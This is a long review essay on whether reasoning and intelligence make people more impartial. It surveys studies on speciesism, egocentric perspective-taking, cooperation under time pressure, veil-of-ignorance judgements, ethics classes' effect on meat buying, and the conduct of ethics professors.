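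The reasoning score is an imperfect measure of ability because it relied mainly on what people said about how they think and left out the bat-and-ball puzzles, which did not fit statistically with the other measures. Effective altruists have also chosen to join a movement that praises both reasoning and impartiality. People who like arguments may join for the reasoning and then adopt impartiality from other members, in which case their ability alone would not have made them impartial.

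### Concern for animals

The evidence on speciesism concerns thinking style more than ability. In 2019 Lucius Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber published a questionnaire that measures speciesism. People who scored high on it also tended to score higher on racism, sexism and homophobia, and lower on actively open-minded thinking. People willing to question their own beliefs may be more likely to question the belief that humans matter more than animals. But people who have rejected that common belief might also describe themselves as open-minded because they changed their minds about it.

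Open-minded thinking is also different from the ability to solve hard problems, so its link with speciesism doesn't show that more intelligent people are less speciesist. Comparisons by age give some reason to doubt that they are. In Wilks and Caviola's studies of sinking-boat dilemmas, adults favoured humans over animals much more than young children did, even though adults reason better.

Other psychologists have developed a questionnaire that measures the breadth of moral concern by asking people which beings, from relatives to animals and plants, deserve it. In six studies, people with broader concern tended to have more empathy, identify more with all humanity and feel more connected to nature. Broader concern also predicted willingness to make personal sacrifices for others. Since these findings are mostly about what people feel and whom they identify with, broad concern probably has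 sources other than reasoning, though reasoning may also contribute.

*People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025), a news report, describes two studies in which people with higher cognitive ability agreed less strongly with all the moral values measured. These results seem to point away from moral improvement altogether. If ability made people more impartial, they might care less about loyalty to their group but more about fairness and preventing harm to anyone. The finding is hard to interpret, though, because a person who agrees less strongly with every moral statement may still rank the statements in the same order. People with higher ability might also see exceptions to general statements and so avoid the strongest answers.

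### Endorsing impartiality and acting on it

Any effect of intelligence on whether people accept an impartial principle would matter more if those who accept one also cared more equally about others. Psychologists use the term "impartial beneficence" for the principle that people should promote everyone's well-being, regardless of personal relationships, and measure agreement with it on a short scale. One item says that a person is morally required to sacrifice their own leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life in an emergency.

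Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2025), in *Impartial Beneficence Predicts Greater and More Uniform Concern for Others*, compared people's agreement with the principle of impartial beneficence to their judgements about particular relationships. They ran three preregistered studies with a total of 1,716 American participants. Participants in the first study judged how much people in various relationships ought to care for each other, those in the second judged how much blame someone deserves for failing to provide care, and those in the third reported how guilty they would feel for failing to provide it themselves. People who agreed more with impartial beneficence showed more concern overall and spread it more evenly across relationships.

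Earp and colleagues found no sign that impartiality makes people colder towards their friends and family, as critics such as Williams fear it does. People who endorsed the principle cared much more than average about distant others and still had a high level of concern for people close to them. For example, if a typical person rated the duty to care for a sibling at 90 out of 100 and for a stranger at 30, an impartial person might give ratings of 90 and 60.

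In judgements like these, participants can say that siblings and strangers both deserve a great deal of care without choosing between them, but a person with one free evening can visit only one. *Impartial Beneficence Trade-Offs* (Ragelis, 2026) reports two large British studies of such conflicts. People who believed that everyone's well-being matters equally were more willing to help a stranger instead of a friend when the stranger's need was greater. This makes it less likely that they only claim to accept the principle. However, a choice between a friend and a stranger leaves out the person's own interests, where egocentric bias would have the strongest effect.

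The results from Earp and colleagues and from Ragelis support the idea that a person who accepts an impartial principle also weighs other people's needs more evenly. Neither compared people by cognitive ability, so the results don't show that more able people are more likely to accept the principle. They also don't show that anyone accepted it because of an argument, since someone who already cared about strangers would readily agree with it.

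### What could produce the correlations

Even a reliable correlation between ability and tolerance would not show that better reasoning makes people tolerant. People with higher ability are more likely to go to university. If universities teach tolerance, graduates will tend to be more able and more tolerant, even if none of them became tolerant through reasoning.

PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views but only after college* (2026) describes research on this possibility, including data from 3,291 middle-aged parents in the Minnesota Twin Family Study. The researchers proposed that college encourages students to evaluate the existing social order critically, and that students with stronger cognitive skills absorb these lessons more fully. On this account, ability makes people better at learning what they are taught. The same students might have become less tolerant at a university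 that taught that their own nation was superior, much as the people who were good at detecting patterns in Lick's research learned whichever stereotype they were shown.

Comparing people with the same amount of education only partly separates the influence of reasoning from other influences of schooling. If education makes people more tolerant by improving their reasoning, holding education constant removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. If they don't hold it constant, they may mistake the influence of teachers and classmates for the influence of reasoning.

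Political ideology raises a similar difficulty. Onraet and colleagues found that people with higher ability tended to support right-wing attitudes less (a correlation of −0.20, about the same size as for prejudice). People tend to dislike groups whose values they think are opposed to their own. If people with higher ability are on average somewhat further to the left, they will report less dislike of the groups the left defends and more dislike of the groups it opposes, which is the pattern Brandt and Crawford found. A general increase in impartiality would have reduced dislike of both kinds of group.

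People may also answer questionnaires in ways that make them look good. More intelligent respondents may be quicker to see that a question measures racism and may know better which answer educated people approve of. This would explain why white Americans with higher ability reject prejudice without supporting more remedies for it. It also fits their greater willingness to say they dislike big business, since few of their friends would think worse of them for that.

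Feigning tolerance is somewhat harder when a measure's purpose is less obvious. Participants in Lick's game had no particular reason to think that noses were being studied, and the better pattern detectors discriminated more. In the car experiment, where each student saw only one version, ability made no difference. Two kinds of task are too few to prove that more able people only pretend to be more tolerant, but researchers who rely on openly worded questions about prejudice probably overstate how much ability reduces it.

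## Experiments that make people reason more or less

People who score well on intelligence tests also differ from others in schooling, politics and much else, so comparing the two groups can't show what reasoning itself does. Experimenters therefore randomly assign people to think more or less about the same question. They have hurried some participants, paid some for accuracy, and asked others to imagine being someone else. The results show fairly clearly that people tend to misjudge others less when they think longer. It is much less clear whether thinking longer changes how much weight people give to others.

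### Starting from one's own point of view

In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004), Epley, Keysar and colleagues proposed that people work out what someone else sees or thinks by starting from their own perspective. If they know that the other person's situation is different, they adjust a little and ask whether the new answer is plausible. If it isn't, they adjust again, and they stop at the first answer that seems good enough.

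Suppose a teacher is estimating how many of her 100 students followed a lecture. It was clear to her, so she starts near 100. She remembers that the material was new to them and tries 85, which still seems too high, then 70, which seems possible. Anything from 40 to 70 would have seemed possible, but she stops at 70 because she started from above. If the true figure is 55, she has made an egocentric error even though she tried to correct for one.

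If adjusting takes time, hurried people should be more egocentric. Epley and colleagues tested this with 96 students at the University of Chicago, who listened to messages that a man called Tom had supposedly left on a friend's answering machine. In one, Tom said that you had to see a certain comedian to believe how hilarious he was. Some students had read that Tom loved the show and others that he hated it, but the friend didn't know either way. The students said whether the friend would think Tom was being sarcastic. Everyone heard the same recording, so what they had read should not have affected their answers.

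| What the students had read | Expected the friend to hear sarcasm, no hurry | Expected the friend to hear sarcasm, three-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| The event went badly | 50% | 66% |
| The event went well | 45% | 28% |
| Difference | 5 points | 17 + 21 = 38 points |

The 5-point difference among unhurried students was too small to distinguish from chance. Hurried students also answered faster when they expected the friend to share their interpretation (0.82 seconds on average) than when they expected him to differ (1.01 seconds), which is what we would expect if predicting disagreement takes extra steps.

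The unhurried students were told to take their time, which seldom happens in ordinary life. In an earlier study with the same messages, Epley and colleagues said nothing about pace, and private knowledge clearly did influence what students expected the friend to hear.

Motivation matters as well as time. Epley and colleagues gave 61 students at the University of British Columbia a cup of Coke and a cup of Pepsi, told them which was which, and asked what percentage of people who had not been told could identify them. In a pilot test, 50% of such people got it right, which is what guessing would produce. Students with no special reason to be accurate estimated 64.8%. Students who could win a $50 gift certificate for the most accurate answer estimated 54.4%.

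This is good evidence that effort reduces misjudgement. Participants didn't need to care about the tasters to make that effort, since even a complete egoist would want the gift certificate.

Another experiment tested why people stop adjusting too early. Some Harvard students estimated what percentage of readers would take an ambiguous email from Tom as sincere. Others gave the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible. When students knew the event had gone badly, the plausible range ran from about 59% to 73%, and the single estimates averaged 61%. When they knew it had gone well, the range ran from 64% to 78%, and the estimates averaged 78%. In both cases people stopped at or near the end of the range closest to what they knew. They could have done better, without new information, by moving further into the range they already thought plausible.

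A three-second limit lowered the first of those estimates from 61% to 44% but barely changed the range. This replicated the earlier effect of hurrying in a different group of students, although the limit made no statistically significant difference when the event had gone well.

### When extra thought is not enough

Other researchers have found similar effects in conversation. *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?*, a 2024 paper on a language game, describes an experiment in which time pressure stopped speakers from taking account of what their listener could see. In another, children aged eight and ten made more egocentric errors when the task demanded more of their memory. The paper also reports that some critics think these tasks place unusually heavy demands on attention, so a person who looks at the wrong object may know that the speaker can't see it but fail to ignore it. That objection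 applies less to the answering-machine experiment, which had no distracting objects.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Yik, Wong and Zeng (2019), in *Anchoring-and-Adjustment During Affect Inferences*, gave people irrelevant high or low values before asking them to judge how someone in a story felt. Time pressure increased the influence of the high values but not of the low ones. This is only indirect evidence about egocentric bias, because the starting point came from the experimenters rather than the participant's own perspective, and Epley and colleagues had already argued that people adjust differently from starting points they supply themselves.

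Feedback may reduce egocentric bias where thinking alone does not. In *Lifting the curse of knowing*, people who learned how accurate their guesses had been got better at interpreting messages from another person's viewpoint. But they corrected too little, even though they knew they had been making mistakes, and their own understanding of the message still biased them. Only those who received feedback in the form of a narrative managed to set their own understanding aside.

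In all of Epley and colleagues' experiments, participants knew that the other person lacked some information that they themselves had. The researchers think people assume that others see what they see unless there is a clear sign otherwise. Without that sign, more time helps little, because nothing prompts people to adjust that assumption. Stanovich and colleagues said much the same about myside bias, which intelligent people avoid mainly when told to.

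Epley and colleagues expect their account to apply less often to judgments about family and close friends, whose views people already know. It may also fail for groups that seem very different from oneself. A logger guessing what environmentalists think might start from a stereotype of them, and people on opposite sides of a dispute tend to exaggerate how far apart they are. The logger would then assume too much difference from himself, which is the reverse of egocentric projection. If more thought moves people away from their starting point, it would move him away from the stereotype, but the cola experiment doesn't show how far.

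### A game that puts a price on helping others

To study how much weight people give to others' interests, experimenters need choices in which helping someone has a known cost. Economists often use the public goods game. Four players each receive 100 points, which they can later exchange for money, and each privately decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed.

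If everyone contributes everything, the pot of 400 becomes 800 and each player ends up with 200. If one player keeps her points while the other three contribute theirs, the pot of 300 becomes 600, so each of the four gets 150. The free-rider also has the 100 she kept, which makes 250. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 100.

| What the other three do | Your points if you contribute 100 | Your points if you keep 100 | Group total if you contribute | Group total if you keep |
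|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute 100 | 200 | 250 | 800 | 700 |
| None contributes | 50 | 100 | 500 | 400 |

A player who contributes 100 points gets 50 of them back, so she loses 50 whatever the others do. Each of the other three players gains 50. An egoist therefore keeps everything, while an impartial agent contributes everything because the others' gain of 150 outweighs her loss of 50. A player who values the others' points at *w* times her own contributes when *w* × 150 is greater than 50, which means when *w* is more than one third.

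The game measures *w* only coarsely. The experimenter would record no change if reflection raised someone's weight on others from 0.1 to 0.3, because she would still keep her points, or from 0.4 to 1, because she would still contribute them. Many players contribute only some of their points, which nobody following this simple rule would do unless their weight were exactly one third. Some of them may be trying to match what they expect others to contribute, and some may have misunderstood the game.

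### Whether people are more generous before they think

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak used games of this kind to test whether people are selfish by impulse and restrain themselves by thinking, or cooperative by impulse and selfish on reflection. *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012) reports ten studies that supported the second answer. People who decided faster cooperated more. Making people decide quickly also increased their contributions, and making them wait reduced them.

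Rand and his colleagues explained this with what they call the social heuristics hypothesis. In daily life people usually benefit from cooperating, because they meet again and remember favours. They form a habit of cooperating and carry it into the laboratory, where nobody will ever know who kept their points. If they have time to think, they notice that cooperating won't bring them the same benefits there.

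Even if the finding were secure, it would not show that reasoning makes people care less about others. A woman might value other players' points at 0.2 times her own. If contributing takes 50 points from her and gives the others 150, she values their gain at 0.2 × 150 = 30, so on reflection she won't contribute. But if habit makes her feel that cooperating will also earn her goodwill worth 30 points, the total is 60 and she contributes. When she stops to think, she realizes that she won't earn the goodwill and keeps her points, but she still values other players' points at 0.2 times her own.

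The finding does not look secure. Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues at 21 laboratories repeated the seventh of the original studies, a choice Rand (2017) welcomed in *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*. In their *Registered Replication Report* (2017), participants played an anonymous four-person game in which some had to decide within ten seconds and others had to wait at least that long. About 66% of the hurried participants missed the deadline, while 7.5% of the other group answered too soon.

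The original analysis excluded such people. When Bouwmeester and colleagues did the same, hurried participants contributed 10.37 percentage points more than those who waited, compared with 15.31 in the original study. When they included everyone, hurried participants contributed 0.37 points less, compared with 8.6 points more in the original data.

Excluding participants who miss a deadline can make time pressure seem to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a third of participants are quick deciders who always contribute 80% of their money, and the rest are slow deciders who always contribute 50%. Only the quick deciders meet a ten-second deadline, so the hurried group averages 80% once the experimenter drops those who miss it. The other group has to wait ten seconds before deciding, which almost anyone can do, so it keeps both kinds of people and averages 60%. The experimenter finds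 a gap of 20 points, although hurrying changed nobody's contribution.

Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded in the *Registered replication report* that their two analyses together fit this kind of selection and no causal effect of time pressure. Counting people who ignored the deadline shrinks the measured effect, because hurrying can't have much effect on them, but there is a limit to how much. If hurrying had raised contributions by 10 points among the third who obeyed and by nothing among the rest, the hurried group would have contributed about 3.5 points more overall. The replication is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

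Amalie Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments in a meta-analysis, *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (2020). The experiments used time pressure, cognitive load (giving people something to remember while they choose), tiring mental tasks beforehand, or instructions to rely on intuition or emotion. Overall, participants pushed towards intuition cooperated slightly more, but this depended entirely on six experiments that had told people to follow their emotions. Without those six, there was no detectable effect.

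Telling people to follow their feelings reduces their reasoning, but it also suggests what should guide their choices, and many people would take it as a hint to be kind. The experiments that limited reasoning without giving such a hint offer little support for the idea that people are naturally generous and become selfish by thinking, and just as little for the idea that a few more seconds or some spare mental capacity would make them more generous. Small effects in either direction remain possible, and an average effect near zero could also result from people responding in opposite ways.

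### Choosing without knowing who one will be

In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) changed the question people thought about rather than how long they had to think. They turned the thought experiment behind Harsanyi's impartial observer into a short exercise and tested it in seven experiments with 6,261 participants.

One of their cases was the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person off a footbridge into its path. Participants doing the exercise first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six, and said what they would want purely for their own sake. Their chance of surviving would be five in six with the push and one in six without it. They then judged whether pushing was morally acceptable in the ordinary version of the dilemma, without the imagined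 odds. They were more likely to approve of pushing than a control group that saw only the ordinary version.

Huang and colleagues found a shift in the same direction in a medical dilemma, a real decision between donating to a more or a less effective charity, and a question about how self-driving cars should behave when someone has to die.

However, a person who refuses to push may be rejecting utilitarianism without favouring anybody. He may care equally about all six people and think it wrong to kill one as a means of saving the others. The participants were not on the tracks themselves either, so the footbridge case shows a change of moral opinion but provides little evidence about egocentric bias.

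The same research group later ran an experiment in which self-interest was easier to see. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they asked Americans whether it was acceptable for a doctor to give a hospital's last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived moments earlier. Either patient would live to 80 if saved, so the younger would gain 55 years of life and the older 15. In the larger of two studies, 53% of the control group said yes, compared with 61% of participants who had first imagined having an equal chance of being either patient.

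Among participants aged 60 or over, 33% of the control group accepted giving priority to the younger patient, compared with 62% of those who did the exercise. Among all participants who did the exercise, age no longer made a detectable difference. This looks like a real reduction in self-serving judgement, because the older participants moved towards a policy that would count against people like them. The two groups included only 110 people aged 60 or over, so the size of the change is uncertain.

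This study also had a problem with exclusions. The researchers dropped 522 people who failed a comprehension question, and more people failed in the group that did the exercise. But when the researchers included everyone, the figures were still 53% and 61%, so the result did not depend on the exclusions, unlike in the study of cooperation under time pressure.

### More reasoning or a different standpoint

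Participants who did the exercise thought about probabilities, numbers and other people's positions before giving their moral judgement. The control group did not, so extra reasoning of any kind might have produced the shift.

Huang and colleagues tested this with a dilemma about a self-driving car, which could carry on and kill nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its one passenger. One group imagined having 1 chance in 10 of being the passenger and 9 in 10 of being a pedestrian, which meant an equal chance of being any of the ten people. Another group imagined having 9 chances in 10 of being the passenger. Both groups did the same sort of arithmetic and took the same viewpoints. Later, the first group was more willing to approve of cars that minimise deaths.

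This is strong evidence that the amount of reasoning does not explain the result, but weaker evidence that impartial thinking does. Self-interest favoured swerving in the first group and driving on in the second, so each group might have stuck to the answer it had just given. Huang and colleagues say that further experiments ruled out this kind of anchoring.

Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, object to the odds. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, explain that someone with a 90% chance of being a pedestrian has a selfish reason to protect pedestrians. This is true, and Huang and colleagues intended it: they asked participants to choose selfishly at that stage. Treating ten people equally requires these odds. The result that needs explaining is that people keep to the same answer afterwards, when the imagined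 odds no longer apply.

Martin and two colleagues ran an experiment in which participants had even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian, so neither choice gave them a better chance of surviving. According to Bruno and colleagues, these participants were still more likely to favour saving the greater number than participants who saw the crash only as the passenger. The effect therefore does not seem to require a selfish bet on being in the majority. However, part of the difference may arise because the comparison group took the perspective of the person who would die.

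Bruno and colleagues asked Italian participants to judge such crashes behind different kinds of veil and then with their own position revealed. The veil affected their judgements, but the effect seemed to depend on the order in which they received the information. The order should have mattered less if the exercise taught people a lasting principle. Participants were also less inclined to save the greater number when they were personally involved.

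*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, by a different team, used a game with real rewards. Each of 2,508 participants joined a group that harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. Some positions in the group were much more productive than others. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the worst-off member or maximise the group's total harvest. Those who did not yet know their position chose to help the worst-off member more often than those who knew it. They were also more likely to stand by their choice in a later round, when they knew how it would affect them.

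Participants in Huang and colleagues' study moved towards the greatest total, while participants in this study moved towards helping whoever had least. Both groups became less attached to a particular position, but they did not converge on one rule. Harsanyi and Rawls similarly reached different conclusions from similar starting points.

The experimenters told people to take the impartial standpoint or hid the facts they would have needed to favour themselves. The results therefore don't show that people who reason more will take up that standpoint by themselves. A juror who already wants to be fair could use the exercise to work out what is fair. But a landlord setting a rent, with no one to prompt him, may think about it at length without imagining being his tenant.

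### What each method changes

| Method | What it changes | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | How long people can think | Understanding of the task, and who meets the deadline |
| Cognitive load | How much attention people have to spare | Understanding of the task |
| Reward for accuracy | How hard people try to be right | Little, when one answer is correct |
| Instructions to trust emotion | What people base their choice on | What they think the experimenter wants |
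| Veil of ignorance | The standpoint people reason from | Which moral rule comes to mind |

The first three methods come closest to varying the amount of reasoning. In Epley and colleagues' experiments, time and rewards moved people towards an answer the experimenters could check. No such answer exists for how much of one's money to share, which may be one reason extra time has no consistent effect on sharing. Someone who thinks longer about the cola test is trying to get closer to the true percentage, while in the public goods game they may be looking for the fairest choice or the most profitable one.

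In Epley, Caruso and Bazerman's experiments on dividing scarce resources, instructing participants to take another person's perspective made their judgements of what was fair less selfish but their behaviour more selfish. Measuring only the judgements would have suggested that the instruction reduced selfishness.

Most of the games also involve small sums and anonymous strangers. A player who gives away half of a few dollars may not give away half of a month's wages. Extra thought might also change how much of her wages she gives, even if it doesn't change how much she gives of a few dollars, because she has more reason to think carefully about the larger sum.

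Anonymous games also leave out the relationships that most partiality is about. Suppose a man gives his daughter's good 0.9 times the weight of his own, and a stranger's good 0.2 times. Reflection could raise the stranger's weight, lower his daughter's, or do neither, and each result would matter to the dispute between impartialists and their critics. A game with three strangers can give evidence only about the weight he gives strangers.

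Cooperation within a group is also weak evidence about ethnocentric bias. The ethnocentric agents in Hammond and Axelrod's simulation helped every neighbour of their own colour, so they would have looked generous in an experiment with only one colour. To test whether reasoning reduces that bias, an experimenter would have to let players benefit outsiders at their own group's expense and vary how much the players think.

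The public goods game and the veil exercises described here involve only humans. A veil exercise could ask people to imagine an equal chance of being a farmer or one of his pigs. Many would probably object that they could never have been a pig, and they would have to get past that objection before the exercise could change how much weight they give to the pig.

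## Ethics teaching, professional ethicists and the historical record

Most laboratory experiments give people seconds or minutes to think, and reasoning may need longer to change what they care about. Ethics students spend weeks on moral questions, and professional ethicists spend decades. Societies have argued for centuries about slavery, torture and cruelty to animals. If sustained reasoning makes people more impartial, the effect should appear in at least some of these cases.

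### A lesson on eating meat

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) found very little research on whether university ethics classes change what students do. Two laboratory studies of honesty and two economics studies of donations to student charities suggested no overall effect, but four studies were too few to settle the question.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel then studied the question with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer. Singer and Cokelet expected a lesson on the ethics of eating meat to reduce how much meat students bought, while Schwitzgebel expected it to change only their opinions.

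*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports results for 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat. Students in these groups read an article by James Rachels arguing that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, and discussed it for 50 minutes. They could also watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. The other groups had a similar lesson on charity, based on an article by Singer.

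About a week later, 43% of students who had the meat lesson agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had the charity lesson. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be full meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% after the meat lesson, contrary to Schwitzgebel's prediction. It stayed at 52% after the charity lesson.

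Only one student seemed to have become a vegetarian. Meat purchases fell because many students bought somewhat less, and the fall lasted at least several weeks. Students' opinions predicted their purchases poorly, with a correlation of only −0.13 between calling factory-farmed meat unethical and buying meat. Many students may therefore have bought less meat for some reason other than a change of opinion.

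A second measure of behaviour showed no effect. The researchers gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with well-advertised vegan dishes, and in both groups 10% of those who used it chose a meal without meat. But only a third of students used the voucher, so the result is compatible with a difference of about six percentage points in either direction.

The researchers also did not assign students to topics fully at random. In the spring classes, students signed up for groups without knowing their topic, and the researchers controlled enrolment so that the sorting was close to random. They couldn't do this in the autumn. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and everyone who taught the meat lesson was a vegetarian. In Scientific American, Nina Strohminger said she wanted the effect to be real but could not rule out some unknown difference between the groups.

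The charity lesson came closer to testing whether students favour themselves over other people. In his article, Singer argues that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a poor person's life. Yet students who had this lesson were no more likely to condemn luxury spending than those who had the meat lesson, and they agreed slightly less strongly that they planned to avoid it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some students reacted against being challenged, or realised more clearly how much they would have to give up.

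### The argument or the film

The film might have produced the whole effect, since a third of the students in the meat groups watched all of it and another quarter watched part. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a 2019 follow-up that gave all 730 students in the analysis the meat lesson but showed the film in only about half of the groups. This time, most of the teaching assistants were not vegetarians.

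The lesson changed opinions just as much without the film. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 35% to 51% in the groups that saw the film and from 37% to 56% in the groups that did not. At the end of the lesson, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 36% of those who had seen the film did so, compared with 41% of those who had not.

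The receipts are harder to interpret. Only 113 of the students used their campus cards for food, so the researchers compared them with 226 students who had not taken the classes.

| Group | Purchases of $4.99 or more with meat, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, meat lesson | 52% | 45% |
| 2017, charity lesson | 52% | 52% |
| 2019, meat lesson with film | 51% | 37% |
| 2019, meat lesson without film | 50% | 47% |
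| 2019, no lesson | 52% | 53% |

The fall from 50% to 47% without the film could easily be due to chance. When the researchers counted purchases of any size, meat fell from 30% to 25% in that group, a drop just large enough to be statistically significant. Students probably changed what they bought somewhat even without the film, though the film may have made the change larger.

Even without the film, students were exposed to social influence as well as the argument. After the first experiment, Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected social influence mattered most and rational argument least, while his co-authors gave reason a larger role. The follow-up produced some evidence for each view. Meat purchases fell by similar amounts whether or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian, which suggests that students were not simply copying their teachers. But the share of students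 who pledged ranged from 5% to 79% across groups. In one group, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

Students may also change what they buy because they have corrected a belief about animals rather than because they care more about them. A student who learns that pigs on factory farms suffer more than he had assumed may stop buying pork, though he cares about pigs no more than before.

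Such changes can be temporary. In another experiment, Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave economics students at Occidental College a talk on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of eating less of it. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54% of these students' lunches and dinners, then gradually returned to roughly the earlier level by the end of the year. Even the initial fall is weak evidence of impartiality, because the health benefits would give a complete egoist a reason to eat less meat.

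### What ethicists say and do

A career spent studying ethics might change behaviour much more than a single lesson can. In 2009 Schwitzgebel and another philosopher, Joshua Rust, surveyed professors in five American states. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) compares 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments.

| Answer | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
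|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly eating the meat of mammals is morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Eat such meat at no meals in a typical week | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Giving 10% of one's income to charity is morally good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Typical share of income given in 2008, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) found that ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but the difference in how many had eaten meat the evening before was small enough to be due to chance. Ethicists also set a higher standard for how much professors should give to charity, yet reported giving about the same as professors outside philosophy. They conclude that ethicists did not behave significantly better than both other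 philosophers and professors outside philosophy on any issue.

However, the survey could have missed a modest effect. The share of ethicists who ate meat at their last evening meal was 8 percentage points lower than the share of professors outside philosophy, a gap about the size of the change in the students' receipts in 2017. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from 18 points lower to 2 points higher. A larger share of ethicists also said they ate no meat from mammals, which suggests that a minority act on their views.

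Nobody checked what the professors ate or gave to charity, and some of their answers were doubtful. Of those who said they ate meat at one meal a week, 21% also said they had eaten it the previous evening. The expected figure would be about 14% even if they ate meat only in the evening.

The researchers also checked voting records and membership of the American Philosophical Association, and sent professors emails that seemed to come from students. Ethicists did no better than the other groups on any of these measures. Of the 122 respondents who claimed to answer every student email and were known to have a working address, only 31% answered all three messages.

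The researchers also tested generosity directly by offering half the professors a $10 donation to a charity of their choice for completing the survey. The offer raised the response rate from 59% to 67% among other philosophers but left it at 59% among ethicists. This is a weak test, since someone who already gives thousands of dollars a year may not bother with a survey to add $10.

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, pooled 17 measures of behavior, including whether philosophers slammed doors during conference talks and whether ethics books went missing from libraries. Ethicists broke the relevant norm in 20.8% of observations and other philosophers in 21.1%. This is good evidence that the two groups behave much alike in everyday matters, but few of the measures concern impartiality. Keeping in touch with one's mother, for example, is a duty to a particular person,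 and a strict impartialist might do it less often to have more time for strangers.

### Why ethicists might not behave better

Schwitzgebel and Rust describe several simple accounts of what moral reasoning does. If ethicists reason more about their conduct than other professors but are otherwise like them, these accounts lead to different predictions about ethicists.

| What moral reasoning does | Ethicists' conduct | Match between their judgements and their conduct |
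|---|---|---|
| Improves both judgement and conduct | Better | Closer |
| Changes neither | The same | The same |
| Finds excuses for what they would do anyway | The same | Closer |
| Finds excuses that free them to behave worse | Worse | Closer |
| Improves judgement but not conduct | The same | Looser |

The results for conduct count against the first and fourth accounts, but those for consistency don't clearly favour any of the others. Across all the issues, the correlation between people's judgments and their conduct was 0.16 for ethicists and 0.15 for each of the other groups.

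The results differ by issue. All three groups voted equally often, but ethicists who thought voting especially important voted more often, while among professors outside philosophy this belief was unrelated to turnout. This is what we would expect if ethicists adjust their principles to suit their habits. Ethicists' judgements about charity predicted their giving less well than other professors' judgements did, which fits the idea that reasoning changes judgement but not conduct.

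The excuse-making account also has trouble explaining ethicists' views on eating meat. Sixty percent of ethicists condemned it, although skilled reasoners looking for excuses could easily have concluded that it is fine, as most professors outside philosophy seem to think. The ethicists who condemned it appear to have accepted an unwelcome conclusion without fully acting on it, since 27% of them had eaten meat the evening before.

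Ethicists may judge their own conduct by comparing it with that of the people around them. Most of their colleagues eat meat and give a few per cent of their income to charity, so an ethicist who does the same may feel decent enough. Schwitzgebel and colleagues think this could explain why a single lesson affects students more than a career in ethics affects professors, since a classroom discussion can change what students believe their peers approve of. They also mention Eddy Nahmias's suggestion that philosophers changed most as undergraduates. If so, comparing ethicists with other philosophers would hide the effect, because both groups took ethics classes at that age.

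People choose to become ethicists, so the groups may also have differed from the start. If ethics attracts people who find it hard to behave well, and studying it brings them up to the average, a survey would find no difference even though reasoning had helped. Or ethicists might work mostly on abstract questions and think about what they themselves eat no more than chemists do. A single survey of established professors cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, therefore treat the findings as challenging, but not refuting, the view that reasoning has great power over conduct.

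Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* quotes their conclusion that ethicists had stricter views but did not differ in behaviour or consistency. The one exception was that German-speaking ethicists were more likely than other professors to be vegetarians. Together with the American figures for people who eat no meat from mammals, this suggests that diet may be an issue on which philosophical argument influences conduct.

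Hou, Ding and Yu (2024), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, ran the survey in mainland China and added three issues concerning Confucian virtues. Only about 8% of the professors they approached responded (368 of 4,482), compared with 58% in the American survey, so the respondents may not be typical of Chinese professors.

### Pinker's historical claim

Reasoning might change societies even if it has little effect on individual professors. An argument against slavery can persuade a few people, who change the law, and later generations grow up thinking slavery is obviously wrong. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that something like this has happened.

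Pinker's evidence of moral progress covers many kinds of violence. Homicide rates in western Europe fell from tens of killings per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to around one in the twentieth century. Governments abolished judicial torture and slavery. In recent decades people in many countries have become less willing to accept racist violence, wife-beating, the persecution of gay people and cruelty to animals.

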